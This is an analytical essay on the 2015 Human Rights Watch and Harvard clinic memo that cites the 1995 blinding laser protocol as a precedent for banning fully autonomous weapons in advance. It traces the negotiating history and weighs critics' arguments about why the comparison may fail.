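# "Precedent for Preemption": the 2015 Human Rights Watch and Harvard memo on blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

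## How blinding lasers came to be banned in 1995

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School gave diplomats in Geneva an 18-page memo, *Precedent for Preemption*. They called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which would select and engage targets without meaningful human control, before any existed. Their model was an October 1995 treaty that outlawed laser weapons designed to blind people, so much of the strength of their case depends on what that treaty covers and how states came to accept it.

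### The convention and the legal terms

The 1995 treaty is Protocol IV to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW's main text contains technical provisions, such as those on amendment and entry into force, while separate protocols restrict particular weapons. A state had to accept at least two protocols on joining. The original three covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The parties can add protocols for newer weapons, but only by consensus, as Carnahan and Robertson (1996) point out in *The Protocol on "Blinding Laser Weapons"*. One determined state can therefore block a new protocol, and in early 1995 the United States firmly opposed one on blinding lasers.

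Any CCW protocol builds on older rules of the law of war. Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive to the military advantage. Soldiers have a protection of their own in the rule against superfluous injury, which is harm beyond what a military purpose requires. States set out the reasoning in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, when they banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams: the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, disabling men is enough for that, and a weapon that uselessly aggravates the suffering of disabled men goes further than the aim allows. (Treaties also speak of "unnecessary suffering". Carnahan and Robertson trace both English phrases to a single French one, *maux superflus*.)

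The Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, provides that where no treaty covers a case, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Some lawyers think these standards can make a weapon unlawful by themselves, while others treat them as a guide to interpreting the rest of the law.

The legal argument over lasers was mainly about superfluous injury, since a laser beam is not an indiscriminate weapon and the expected victim was a soldier. This made the case harder to argue, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), the fullest account of the negotiations, written by a lawyer who took part in them for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Officials readily agreed that civilians deserved protection, but many found it difficult to accept any limit on the harm done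 to soldiers in combat, particularly by a weapon that left its victims alive.

### From a Swedish proposal to a campaign

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, a report in the trade magazine Laser Focus World. The sustained effort began in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked the International Conference of the Red Cross to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states with an interest in such weapons objected, and most of the others regarded the subject as science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the United Nations in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

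The ICRC then held four meetings of experts to establish the facts. The first, in June 1989, considered whether anyone was likely to manufacture blinding lasers on any scale and whether the beams would blind people in most cases. The second, in mid-1990, examined the technical and medical details. In November 1990, doctors, surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries. The last meeting, a round table in April 1991, discussed the law, and 37 government officials from 22 countries attended in a personal capacity.

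The ICRC held the third of these meetings because opponents of regulation kept saying that it is better to be blind than dead. According to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996), the experts answered that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they injure, and that half of all wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, while a soldier blinded by a laser never does. On these figures, blindness should be compared with an ordinary wound rather than with death, and it is much worse. The figures do not rebut the US Army lawyers' 1988 argument that many lawful wounds last beyond the war and that the law does not require weapon designers to avoid them. The 1991 experts never settled whether blinding by laser was already illegal, but a large majority wanted a specific rule and thought a new CCW protocol was the sensible place for it.

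In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly so that states could tighten its protocol on landmines, and Sweden pressed hard to leave room on the agenda for other proposals. A Group of Governmental Experts, the formal body in which CCW states discuss or draft new rules, prepared the conference in four meetings. In August 1994 Sweden proposed a ban on using laser beams against people with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging their eyesight. In a working paper submitted with the proposal, Sweden argued that a general principle was not enough when states needed a definite answer about a new weapon, and it assured other armies that it did not want to deny anyone laser technology. Twelve of the thirteen states that spoke at that session approved of a ban. By January 1995 support had grown to 25 states, and the United States was alone in opposing any protocol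 at all.

Outside the conference rooms, the ICRC circulated a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and medical and veterans' associations joined the call for a ban. In spring 1995 a Chinese company advertised a portable eye-injuring laser at an arms fair, which also helped the campaign because ministries could no longer easily think of the weapon as a remote prospect.

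Human Rights Watch entered the campaign in May 1995 with a report that identified ten American laser weapon programmes, the first public account of all of them. Its second report, *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), came out in September, just before the review conference, and added six more programmes in military laboratories. In it, the organisation also called for a stronger treaty than states agreed to, one that would prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, ban the production, use and transfer of every laser weapon that could blind, and set up a system of verification.

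### The American reversal

The United States had the most to give up. By estimates that Human Rights Watch cited, it had spent more than $400 million on research and testing, though it had not fully fielded any system. Of the ten programmes in the May report, five were active and five dormant. They included the vehicle-mounted Stingray and the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS). In February 1995 President Clinton was still telling members of Congress that talks on lasers might draw attention away from landmines. Pressure continued, and 51 senators and representatives signed a letter on 31 July. The Pentagon reviewed its policy. On 31 August the military awarded a $16.8 million contract for fifty LCMS units and 25 training versions. But the next day Secretary of Defense William Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent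 blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to ban them. On 5 October his deputy cancelled the LCMS.

Part of the explanation seems to be that the armed forces did not much want the weapon. Peters reports that Perry found little support among senior officers for the idea that blinding was a useful or appropriate method of warfare. She was a consultant to Human Rights Watch and names none of these officers, but she also quotes a Pentagon official, Jan Lodal, who told the press that September that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Human Rights Watch had reached much the same view after interviewing people inside the programmes, concluding that long-range guided weapons left lasers only a marginal role in a major battle. Doswald-Beck puts more weight on outside pressure, and credits the May report, the press coverage and the ICRC's own contacts with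 prompting the Pentagon's review. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since outside pressure forced the Pentagon to make a decision and the armed forces gave up little that they wanted.

Human Rights Watch distrusted the new policy at first, suspecting that the Pentagon had chosen the words "unenhanced vision" so that it could keep the LCMS and every other existing programme. It soon proved wrong about the LCMS, but the phrase went into the treaty.

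### What states agreed in Vienna

The review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995. Its German committee chairman, Ambassador Hoffmann, set aside only four half-days for lasers because mines were the main business. On 3 October a small group of the states most concerned worked out the most disputed wording and presented it to the rest as the only version possible. Fifteen states said afterwards they would have preferred something stricter. The conference adopted Protocol IV on 13 October, while the talks on mines ended in deadlock.

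Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. Much of this wording is the Pentagon's, from 1 September. Delegates argued mostly about the word "specifically". The Americans took it to cover a weapon even if blinding was just one of its functions, the French understood it as "exclusively", and the British would have preferred "primarily". At the ICRC's urging, the drafters wrote the American reading into the text, so the ban applies where blinding is the weapon's "sole combat function" or "one of" several.

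The same article forbids parties to transfer such weapons to any state or non-state group. Austria had argued that a party might otherwise give them to a country outside the treaty, which could then use them. Development, production and stockpiling remain lawful. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four refused, arguing that a production ban would need inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them.

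Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid permanently blinding people with any laser system, such as a rangefinder or target designator. An earlier draft went further and banned the use of lasers to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States objected that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might be charged with a war crime. Germany replied that the victims should be the greater concern. The final wording places the duty on states rather than individual soldiers.

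Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental or collateral effect of legitimate military laser use, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". Negotiators added that last phrase, the most contested in the protocol, only in informal talks on the evening of 3 October. A laser that strikes an electronic sensor damages the sensor, but binocular lenses survive and concentrate the beam on the user's retina. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury is deliberate and direct, so no one can honestly call it incidental. Peters agrees about binoculars but still regards the phrase as a significant exemption for weapons that target the eye. On the text alone, her worry seems better founded, because Article 1 protects only unenhanced vision, which does not cover someone looking through binoculars.

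Suppose an army orders a rifle-mounted laser to jam the electronic sights of tanks and to burn the retinas of infantry several hundred metres away. The ban covers the weapon even if troops would use it mostly against tanks, because blinding need only be one of its intended functions. A party to the ban may not fire the weapon at an enemy or sell it to an ally, but may build and store one.

Article 1 does not cover dazzlers, laser devices meant to impair sight only temporarily, because it applies only to weapons intended to blind permanently. The distinction is less clear physically than legally, since a laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will, as Doswald-Beck notes, blind permanently at a shorter one. In 1998 Human Rights Watch complained in a letter to the US defense secretary that the distinction remained "disconcertingly unclear", and made the letter public in *HRW Questions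 US Laser Programs* (1998).

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, with no prospect of recovery. It sets the threshold at visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen eye chart, measured using both eyes. Someone at 20/200 has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight sees from 200 feet. The United States had proposed 20/400, a more severe loss. Professor Marshall, a specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, advised against setting a figure, because acuity measures blur of the kind cataracts cause, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Several delegations still insisted on a number so that they could tell whether someone had broken the rule. Read literally, "using both eyes" means that a soldier who loses sight in only one eye does not count as permanently blind.

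The protocol has no article on compliance. Austria proposed one committing states to consult over problems, but it lapsed for lack of time. States also did not agree to say explicitly that blinding people is illegal, although Mexico, Ecuador and Iran declared that they read the protocol that way. Within three weeks, a US Army lawyer had written a preliminary analysis interpreting the protocol as a ban only on mass blinding, which left armies free to blind individual soldiers. Perry rejected that reading in May 1996.

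Protocol IV needed the consent of twenty states to take effect. Hungary became the twentieth to consent on 30 January 1998, and the protocol entered into force six months later, on 30 July. The Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) reproduces a statement in which the ICRC welcomed the protocol, saying it was the first time since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before its deployment on the battlefield. Peters had made the narrower claim that the ban came before "widescale deployment". The United States ratified the protocol in January 2009. The UN disarmament office's list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, shows that 111 of the CCW's 128 parties had accepted it by March 2025.

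## The memo's case for a ban in advance

By 2015 Protocol IV was twenty years old, and campaigners against fully autonomous weapons had begun to cite it as proof that states could act early. Bonnie Docherty, the memo's lead author, taught at the Harvard clinic and was a senior researcher in the arms division of Human Rights Watch. Three students, Mana Azarmi, Federica du Pasquier and Marium Khawaja, contributed research, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic (2015) noted in its press release *Ramp Up Action to Ban Killer Robots*. Docherty and Steve Goose, the director of the arms division, were due to present the memo at the United Nations in Geneva on the afternoon of 9 November 2015, at a side event, a briefing outside the official programme.

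CCW states had held nine days of informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and 2015, and that week, on 13 November, they were to decide by consensus whether to continue. In the release that Human Rights Watch (2015) issued with the memo, Docherty told governments to "pick up the pace". Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban, and the memo is a piece of advocacy.

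In the memo, Human Rights Watch and the clinic asked the November 2015 meeting to create a Group of Governmental Experts or working group, open to any state, that would spend at least three weeks on fully autonomous weapons in 2016. They then wanted states at the CCW's review conference in December 2016 to agree on a formal negotiating mandate based on that work, with the aim of concluding a protocol banning the weapons within one or two years. Three weeks is a lot compared with the laser talks. According to Doswald-Beck, states held about seven formal sessions on lasers between August 1994 and October 1995, plus informal meetings, though the ICRC had already spent years establishing the facts.

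Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, had already used the laser ban in this way in a shorter memo, sent to CCW delegates for their first informal talks in May 2014. Docherty and her colleagues cite a version from April 2015. *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons for the Current Discussions* (2014) ends with five lessons: bans in advance are not new, public revulsion can be enough to produce one, they can work, they do not interfere with civilian and related military technology, and the ICRC and campaigning groups are valuable to the process. As evidence that such bans work, the group wrote that the conclusion of the protocol halted American and Chinese development of the weapons. The dates do not quite fit, since the Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser eight days before states adopted the protocol.

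Docherty and her colleagues used the reports of the ICRC's expert meetings of 1989 to 1991, papers that Sweden and the ICRC wrote for the preparatory group of experts, the summary records of the 1995 review conference, and documents from regional bodies, mainly a resolution of the European Parliament. From these they drew five parallels between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons.

### Humanity and public conscience

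The Martens Clause, which comes first in the memo, gives campaigners a legal ground for objecting to a weapon that no treaty mentions. Human Rights Watch and the clinic argue that because the laser talks led to a binding protocol, the clause's principles of humanity and dictates of public conscience can justify banning a new weapon in advance. They do not need to settle whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself, because governments should consult it either way when they assess new technology. At the ICRC's 1991 round table, Doswald-Beck had urged officials to take particular account of the clause when deciding, as a matter of policy, whether to restrict a weapon.

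There was also some reason to think that public conscience would turn against lasers. In a report for the review conference, the ICRC (1994) told governments that its medical experts expected blinding weapons to arouse the same kind of fear and disgust as chemical weapons. The experts estimated that if armies blinded people deliberately, serious eye damage might account for a quarter to a half of all casualties. Eye injuries had accounted for 5 to 9 per cent in the Vietnam war.

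The objection to autonomous weapons is to how they choose their victims. Docherty and her colleagues argue that machines lack the compassion and moral sense that sometimes stop a soldier from killing someone he should not. They add, citing an earlier memo of their own, that many people find it profoundly disturbing to hand life-and-death decisions to machines.

"Precedent for Preemption" gives conflicting dates for its most striking quotation about lasers. According to the text, the European Parliament declared in June 1995 that deliberate blinding contravened established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience, which is close to the wording of the Martens Clause. If that date is right, an elected body took this position months before states agreed on the protocol. But the footnote dates the resolution to 4 December 1995, after they had agreed.

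The Parliament adopted the text on 16 November, not on either of those dates, and the European Union's official journal published it on 4 December, according to Parltrack's *Resolution on anti-personal mines and laser weapons* (1995), an entry in a database of parliamentary procedures. Doswald-Beck also dates these words to 16 November. In a separate resolution on 29 June, listed in Parltrack's *Anti-personnel mines* (1995), the Parliament asked for a protocol banning blinding lasers. Docherty and her colleagues probably conflated the two resolutions.

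The mistake matters because the passage about conscience dates from 34 days after the protocol was adopted, so it cannot have helped bring the protocol about. The memo also does not mention that, in the same November resolution, the Parliament regretted that the protocol did not ban production and that it left loopholes, including one for lasers aimed at optical systems.

The remaining evidence comes mostly from people who were already campaigning. According to the footnotes, three phrases from the review conference ("inhumane", "abhorrent to the conscience of humanity" and "unacceptable in the modern world") came from Human Rights Watch itself, the UN Development Programme and a charity for blind people. Only two governments appear in this part of the memo. Chile, which attended as an observer, hoped for guidelines against "inhumane technologies" in general, and China praised the ban after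 it was adopted. The memo quotes no government that relied on the Martens Clause before the adoption, though officials may well have shared the campaigners' revulsion without mentioning the clause.

### Civilians and cheap weapons

Human Rights Watch and the clinic argue that autonomous weapons would endanger civilians more than blinding lasers, so the case for banning them in advance is even stronger. The ICRC warned the 1995 conference that mass-produced lasers could blind "large numbers of soldiers or civilians", and states acted before that happened. Fighters in modern wars often mix with the population, and an autonomous weapon would need to understand human behaviour well enough to tell them from civilians. It would also have to weigh expected civilian deaths against a military gain, which Docherty and her colleagues regard as a matter of human judgement.

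The argument is sound if the danger to civilians was a reason for the laser ban, but the evidence for this is weak. Lasers are not indiscriminate, and several of the memo's quotations seem to come from speeches about something else. Docherty and her colleagues quote a Swiss remark, that nobody had ever lost a war by remaining human, as an example of how much delegates valued protecting civilians. The summary record in the United Nations' *Final Document* (1996) shows that the Swiss delegate, Lucius Caflisch, was describing his country's approach to the whole conference. He then spoke of weapons that increase the suffering of "disabled adversaries", who are soldiers, and mentioned lasers only in the next paragraph. Docherty and her colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a Mexican statement about suffering referred to landmines as well as lasers, and landmines, unlike lasers, were already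 killing civilians in large numbers. The words they quote from Denmark, which hoped for stricter provisions to protect civilians, do not mention lasers.

The argument about proliferation is better founded. The ICRC told the conference that a blinding laser would "cost no more than an ordinary rifle". Its experts had said in 1990 and 1991 that the weapons would inevitably spread because they were light and easy to carry, and that repressive governments, terrorists and criminals would be among the users. They had noted that armies already clipped small lasers to rifles for training, and that a manufacturer could easily make such a device dangerous to the eye. The 1991 round table estimated that the countries ahead in the technology would probably keep their advantage for 20 or 30 years at most, and governments that expect their enemies to catch up have a selfish reason to prefer that nobody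 has the weapon.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic see the same prospect for autonomous weapons. They rely on a July 2015 open letter signed by more than 3,000 artificial intelligence and robotics researchers and some 17,000 others. The signatories predicted that the weapons would need no costly or rare materials and would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". A dictator could also send the weapons against his own people without fearing that they would mutiny, as soldiers might.

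Docherty and her colleagues assert that this reasoning helped to convince armed forces in the 1990s, but they cite no evidence for it, although one of their own sources contains some. Doswald-Beck reproduces the Pentagon's October 1995 explanation for cancelling its rifle-mounted laser. One reason given was the hope of stopping "a proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon". This is better evidence of motive than most of what the memo contains, because it comes from the government with the most to lose and explains a decision that government had just taken.

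Even so, the parallel also points to a limit of a ban. When a weapon is cheap and easy to build, there is more reason to fear that it will spread, but a treaty between states can do less to prevent that. A ban can stop governments from developing a weapon that others then buy, steal or copy. It does much less against a group that can assemble one from ordinary parts, which is roughly what the signatories of the open letter predicted.

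### A clear rule and its limits

The laser talks suggest that states can agree on a new rule while disagreeing about what existing rules cover. India told the 1995 conference that intentional blinding already violated the law of war, and saw merit in a protocol for that reason. Argentina supported one because it thought no existing treaty dealt with laser weapons. Sweden thought the weapons were illegal but wanted to remove other people's doubts. Its 1994 paper arguing for an explicit rule is the best evidence Human Rights Watch and the clinic have on this point.

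Docherty and her colleagues see a similar dispute over autonomous weapons. Some lawyers expect engineers to build machines that can comply with the law of war, and others doubt it. They argue that a treaty banning the weapons would make the question moot, make enforcement easier, and create a stigma that might restrain even states that don't join. Because no one yet knows which lawyers are right, they appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a serious risk of harm justifies action even while the science is uncertain.

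The dispute over autonomous weapons is different in kind, though. By 1991 the ICRC's experts had established what a laser does to a retina, and officials disagreed about whether the law allowed it. With autonomous weapons, they disagree about both the law and what the machines will be able to do. Precaution may be a good answer to that uncertainty, but Sweden's paper does not make the case for it, because Sweden was asking for a definite rule about a known injury.

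A clear rule also has to leave other technology alone, and the fifth parallel is meant to reassure governments that a ban would do so. In 1995 Japan wanted to keep lasers for guidance and measurement, Italy wanted to protect both civilian and military uses, and the Czech Republic accepted a protocol on the understanding that legitimate military uses would continue. Their concerns proved largely unfounded, since twenty years later armies were using laser-guided bombs and surgeons were correcting eyesight with lasers. Human Rights Watch and the clinic say that a ban on fully autonomous weapons would likewise not affect self-driving cars or remotely controlled drones, and that it would stop research only if the technology could serve no other purpose or its makers explicitly intended it for such weapons.

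Docherty and her colleagues are right that worries about legitimate technology did not interfere with the adoption of the protocol, but those worries did shape its content. The American delegate, Michael Matheson, ruled out any restriction on lasers for targeting, range-finding or "countering optical or electro-optical devices". States accepted this condition and wrote an exemption into Article 3, which the European Parliament then called a loophole.

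The memo also proposes a wider ban than Protocol IV, its model. The protocol covers only use and transfer, whereas Human Rights Watch and the clinic want states to ban the development of fully autonomous weapons as well as their use. Production was kept out of the protocol because banning it would have required inspections. That objection would be stronger against a rule about the purpose of research, because inspectors would have to judge what a laboratory meant to do with its work. Docherty and her colleagues do not say how anyone would check compliance with such a rule.

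Some treaties ban development, including the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which the memo mentions in a footnote about protecting legitimate technology. These treaties would be closer models for this part of the proposal. But armies had used chemical weapons on a huge scale long before states banned their development, so the chemical weapons convention is not a precedent for acting in advance.

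### The differences that the memo concedes

Docherty and her colleagues acknowledge that the two weapons raise different legal problems. The case against lasers was mainly about superfluous injury to soldiers, while the case against autonomous weapons is mainly about distinction. The two cases overlap somewhat, since an autonomous weapon might also fail to recognise that a soldier is wounded and out of the fight, and therefore legally protected. The objections under the Martens Clause also differ, because the one to lasers concerned the injury and the one to autonomous weapons concerns the absence of a human decision. Docherty and her colleagues reply that both cases share a concern for the individual victim, and that the protocol remains a precedent for stopping a problematic weapon before its first deployment. Their reply is reasonable if they need the protocol only as an example of states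 acting early.

The remaining differences are about the technology. Blinding lasers are a particular type of weapon, whereas fully autonomous weapons are a broad class. Docherty and her colleagues note this in one sentence but don't explain how negotiators would define a whole class. In Vienna, delegates had argued at length over the single word "specifically", even though they were dealing with only one kind of device that did one kind of harm.

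Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic give more attention to the effect on war. They write that blinding lasers would have been new but not "groundbreaking". The signatories of the open letter, however, thought that autonomous weapons would bring a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. States would race to keep up with their enemies, the balance of power might shift, and more people would suffer than lasers could have blinded. The law of war was written to restrain human beings and might need rethinking. Human Rights Watch and the clinic conclude that these differences make a ban more urgent.

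The greater danger of autonomous weapons is a persuasive reason for states to ban them, but it also makes the ban on blinding lasers a weaker precedent, because a precedent is supposed to show what states are willing to do. States can more easily renounce a minor weapon than one that might decide the next war. If autonomous weapons are as important as Docherty and her colleagues say, the governments best able to build them have the strongest reason to refuse a ban, and under the CCW's consensus rule one refusal is enough to block it.

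### What the speeches of 1995 can prove

Much of the memo's evidence consists of what delegates said in public at the start of the conference, when the main question was almost settled. The United States had already dropped its opposition. On 27 September, the second day of the opening debate, speakers were still unanimous in supporting a laser protocol but divided over landmines, according to a United Nations (1995) press release. The hard bargaining over lasers came later, in a committee and in private talks. Doswald-Beck, who was in Vienna, knew of no comprehensive official record of it. The speeches are useful to a campaigner because they show which arguments governments were comfortable making in public, but they are not evidence of which arguments changed anyone's mind.

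One government, the United States, did explain its change of mind, but the memo's account is more flattering than the record. According to Human Rights Watch and the clinic, the United States pledged to join an emerging consensus on the humanitarian concerns about blinding lasers. In the United Nations summary record, Matheson said the United States had at first wanted to discuss only landmines and had reviewed its position "in view of the widespread wish for a Protocol on laser weapons". He acknowledged that other states were concerned about the weapons, but the reason he gave for the change was that so many of them wanted a treaty.

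The order of events also makes it hard to treat the five concerns as a sufficient explanation. The ICRC had published its experts' findings in 1993 and Sweden had circulated its legal argument in August 1994, yet in January 1995 the United States still opposed any protocol. The states that agreed sooner mostly had less to give up. Of the 25 that supported a protocol by then, only Britain, France, Germany and Russia appeared on Human Rights Watch's May 1995 list of countries alleged to have researched blinding lasers. Over the following months, outside pressure on Washington increased, and the Pentagon found that few senior officers wanted the weapon.

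Docherty and her colleagues mention the officers only in a footnote, and military demand is not among the five parallels they draw. Yet their own evidence suggests that militaries do want autonomous weapons. They cite military planning documents as a sign that the technology is coming, and the press releases of 9 November listed the United States, Britain, China, Israel, Russia and South Korea as already developing weapons with various degrees of autonomy.

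## Why critics reject the comparison, and what the record shows

The main argument against the memo was that militaries want autonomous weapons, a point it discussed only briefly. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof replied to the memo in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), published on the legal website Lawfare on 24 November, two weeks after the side event in Geneva. She argued that Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic had noticed the main differences between the two weapons but had not asked how those differences would affect governments' willingness to give them up. She had already rejected the comparison that June in a footnote to a law review article, *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), disagreeing with Mines Action Canada, among others.

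### Twelve factors

Crootof's reply draws on two historical studies of why some attempts to control weapons succeed. One is her June article, which identifies eight traits that successful bans tend to share. The other, Sean Watts's *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), reviews the record from poison and the crossbow to nuclear weapons and identifies six relevant qualities of the weapon itself (Crootof says seven). Watts, a law professor and army reserve lawyer, thanks Docherty, the memo's lead author, for comments on his drafts, so she had probably encountered this reasoning before.

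Crootof merges the two lists into twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. Five concern the weapon's place in war: it is ineffective, armies have other ways to do the same job, it is not novel, it is unlikely to upset the social or military order, and no state has yet built it into its forces. Three concern harm: the weapon causes superfluous injury by the standards of current medical care, it is inherently indiscriminate, and it is notorious enough to rouse the public and campaigners. The other four are legal and political: states have regulated the weapon or something similar before, enough of them are committed to a ban, the ban is clear and narrow, and others can identify violations.

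These are her judgments on the conditions that matter most to the comparison:

| A ban is more likely if... | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| armies can do without the weapon | Dazzlers can often do the same job | Uniquely effective where a human could not survive or react in time |
| its effects are well understood | Predictable and limited | No other weapon acts so independently, and its uses are largely unexplored |
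| it is not yet in service | Never used in combat | Already in service |
| it causes superfluous injury | Likely, since a milder alternative exists | Not necessarily |
| the ban is clear and narrow | One purpose-built kind of laser | No agreed line between today's weapons and "fully" autonomous ones |
| campaigners can rouse the public | Yes | Yes |

Crootof finds that only one of the twelve factors, civil society engagement, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. She considers the rest irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable, and concludes that the weapons have more in common with crossbows and submarines, which earlier authorities tried and failed to ban, than with blinding lasers.

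Effectiveness is the most important factor in both studies. Crootof found that most failed bans covered weapons that worked extremely well and did what nothing else could do at the time. Watts distinguishes the power to win wars from "access", the ability to reach enemies whom other weapons cannot. Flamethrowers provide access because burning fuel goes round corners into bunkers and caves. States have restricted the use of incendiary weapons near civilians but have not banned their use on soldiers. Aircraft and submarines proved hard to regulate for similar reasons. Like them, autonomous weapons are mostly a new way of delivering ordinary bullets and explosives.

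A score of one in twelve is less damaging to the campaigners' case than it sounds, because the conditions overlap and neither author works out how much each should count. Watts warns that politics, timing and even personalities may matter more than a weapon's technical qualities. When he applied his model to autonomous weapons a year later, in *Autonomous weapons* (Watts, 2016), he found signs of both tolerance and resistance to regulation. Resistance prevailed, largely because the weapons' effectiveness was uncertain, whereas Crootof regards them as already uniquely effective.

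Her score also depends on her definition of autonomous weapons, which covers any system that can independently select and engage targets. Armies have some of those. Docherty and her colleagues mean weapons without meaningful human control, which they say do not exist yet. Under their definition, the condition about weapons already in service favours a ban. The definition helps their case less on effectiveness, since governments may be just as reluctant to give up a weapon whose uses they have not yet discovered.

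Crootof agrees with much of the memo. She calls the laser ban by far the most successful prohibition of a new type of weapon, and she shares many of the worries about autonomous weapons. Hackers might misuse them, they might do things for which international criminal law would hold no one responsible, and they might make it politically easier to start a war. But she thinks states that won't prohibit these weapons may be willing to regulate them. Ideally, states would negotiate a framework convention, a general treaty on autonomous weapons with added protocols on accountability, proliferation and other subjects. Failing that, Crootof supports the memo's request for an open-ended expert group, preferably including industry and civil society. In November 2015 the two sides wanted much the same next step but disagreed about where it should lead.

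### Revulsion or a small sacrifice

Crootof argues that the laser ban succeeded largely because states gave up little by accepting it. An army that wants to disable enemy soldiers can often dazzle them temporarily instead, and American troops in Iraq used dazzlers in 2006 on drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. An army may also lawfully kill soldiers with a laser, but it may not use one designed to blind them permanently, a distinction she calls "morally bizarre" but explainable.

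Watts reaches a similar view from the physics. Wind and gravity hardly affect a laser beam, but it travels in a straight line, so it can hit only what a rifleman could already see and shoot. He also thinks that the laser programmes of the 1990s were aimed mainly at enemy optics. If so, the protocol did not restrict their main purpose. In September 1995 the Pentagon said it had no military requirement for blinding, which is consistent with this account.

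Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic put more weight on the fear of proliferation, which the Pentagon also mentioned when it cancelled its rifle-mounted laser. But this reasoning works best for a weapon of little use to its owner. A government that gains almost nothing from blinding lasers is worse off if they spread, even if it has them first. If a weapon might win battles, the government has to weigh the advantage of having it first against the danger of facing it later.

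Low military value does not explain why states wrote a treaty, however, since armies can drop an unpromising weapon without one. Watts emphasizes that the military loss was small, but he thinks it reasonable to infer that many states supported the protocol because they judged the suffering unnecessary, and he notes that doctors could not repair the damage. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth combine the two explanations in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They argue that governments weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness". Military value counts most in their account, but most states have given up gas even though it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot.

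Chemical weapons are the most awkward case for the critics. Crootof accepts that they have proved useful in many situations and that the ban on them is among the more effective ones. Watts avoids the difficulty by judging that they never offered much advantage. If Crootof is right, states will sometimes renounce a useful weapon that they find repellent enough. But states had seen what gas did in the First World War, and autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury that would provoke the same reaction, since a bullet from a sentry robot does the same damage as one from a human sentry.

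Timing may also have mattered. *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog that does not represent the organisation's official position, begins with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to control early, when people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, but by the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. According to the post, states could escape this dilemma with blinding lasers during a brief "viability window", when the weapons were close enough to being sold that governments took them seriously, but no one had yet used them in war. Campaigners against autonomous weapons would likewise have their best chance when a battle-ready version seemed imminent.

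The argument fits the chronology of the laser ban, but a weapon can also become more attractive to governments as it nears readiness. In 1899 states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Military aviation was advancing quickly when they renewed the ban in 1907, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal. How a government reacts to an imminent weapon presumably depends on the military value it expects the weapon to have.

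The ICRC blog post concedes that the laser campaign is an imperfect analogy and that military benefits may overwhelm efforts at control, but argues that a ban without the United States and Russia would still do much to stigmatise autonomous weapons. Crootof sets a higher standard, arguing that it is difficult to call a ban successful if most of the world ratifies the treaty but the states that make or use the weapon do not.

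### Drawing the line and policing it

Protocol IV has no inspectors. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Communications of the ACM, Wendell Wallach, an ethicist and long-time supporter of such a ban, explained why states would struggle to repeat a ban without inspectors. Blinding lasers were relatively easy to define, and investigators can prove their use after the fact, so the ICRC and campaigning groups can monitor and shame offenders. Lethal autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to many, if not all, weapons. The difference between a lethal and a non-lethal robot may be a switch or a few lines of code, which its owner could remove before an inspection and restore afterwards.

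Crootof cites an existing weapon, the Korean SGR-A1 sentry robot. Reports conflict over how much it can do by itself, and outsiders cannot easily tell. Only the force that deploys such a weapon knows whether a person is supervising it.

Deciding what a ban should cover is also hard. Crootof argues that if it applies only to very advanced autonomy, states may sign, but they will keep the weapons they have now and those they are likely to build soon. If it covers much more, they will refuse to give up technology they consider necessary. She also cites the researcher Nicolas Marsh on a problem with definitions. Campaigners object that robots cannot make the judgments humans can, but a definition that required human-level reasoning would ban only machines that could presumably make those judgments.

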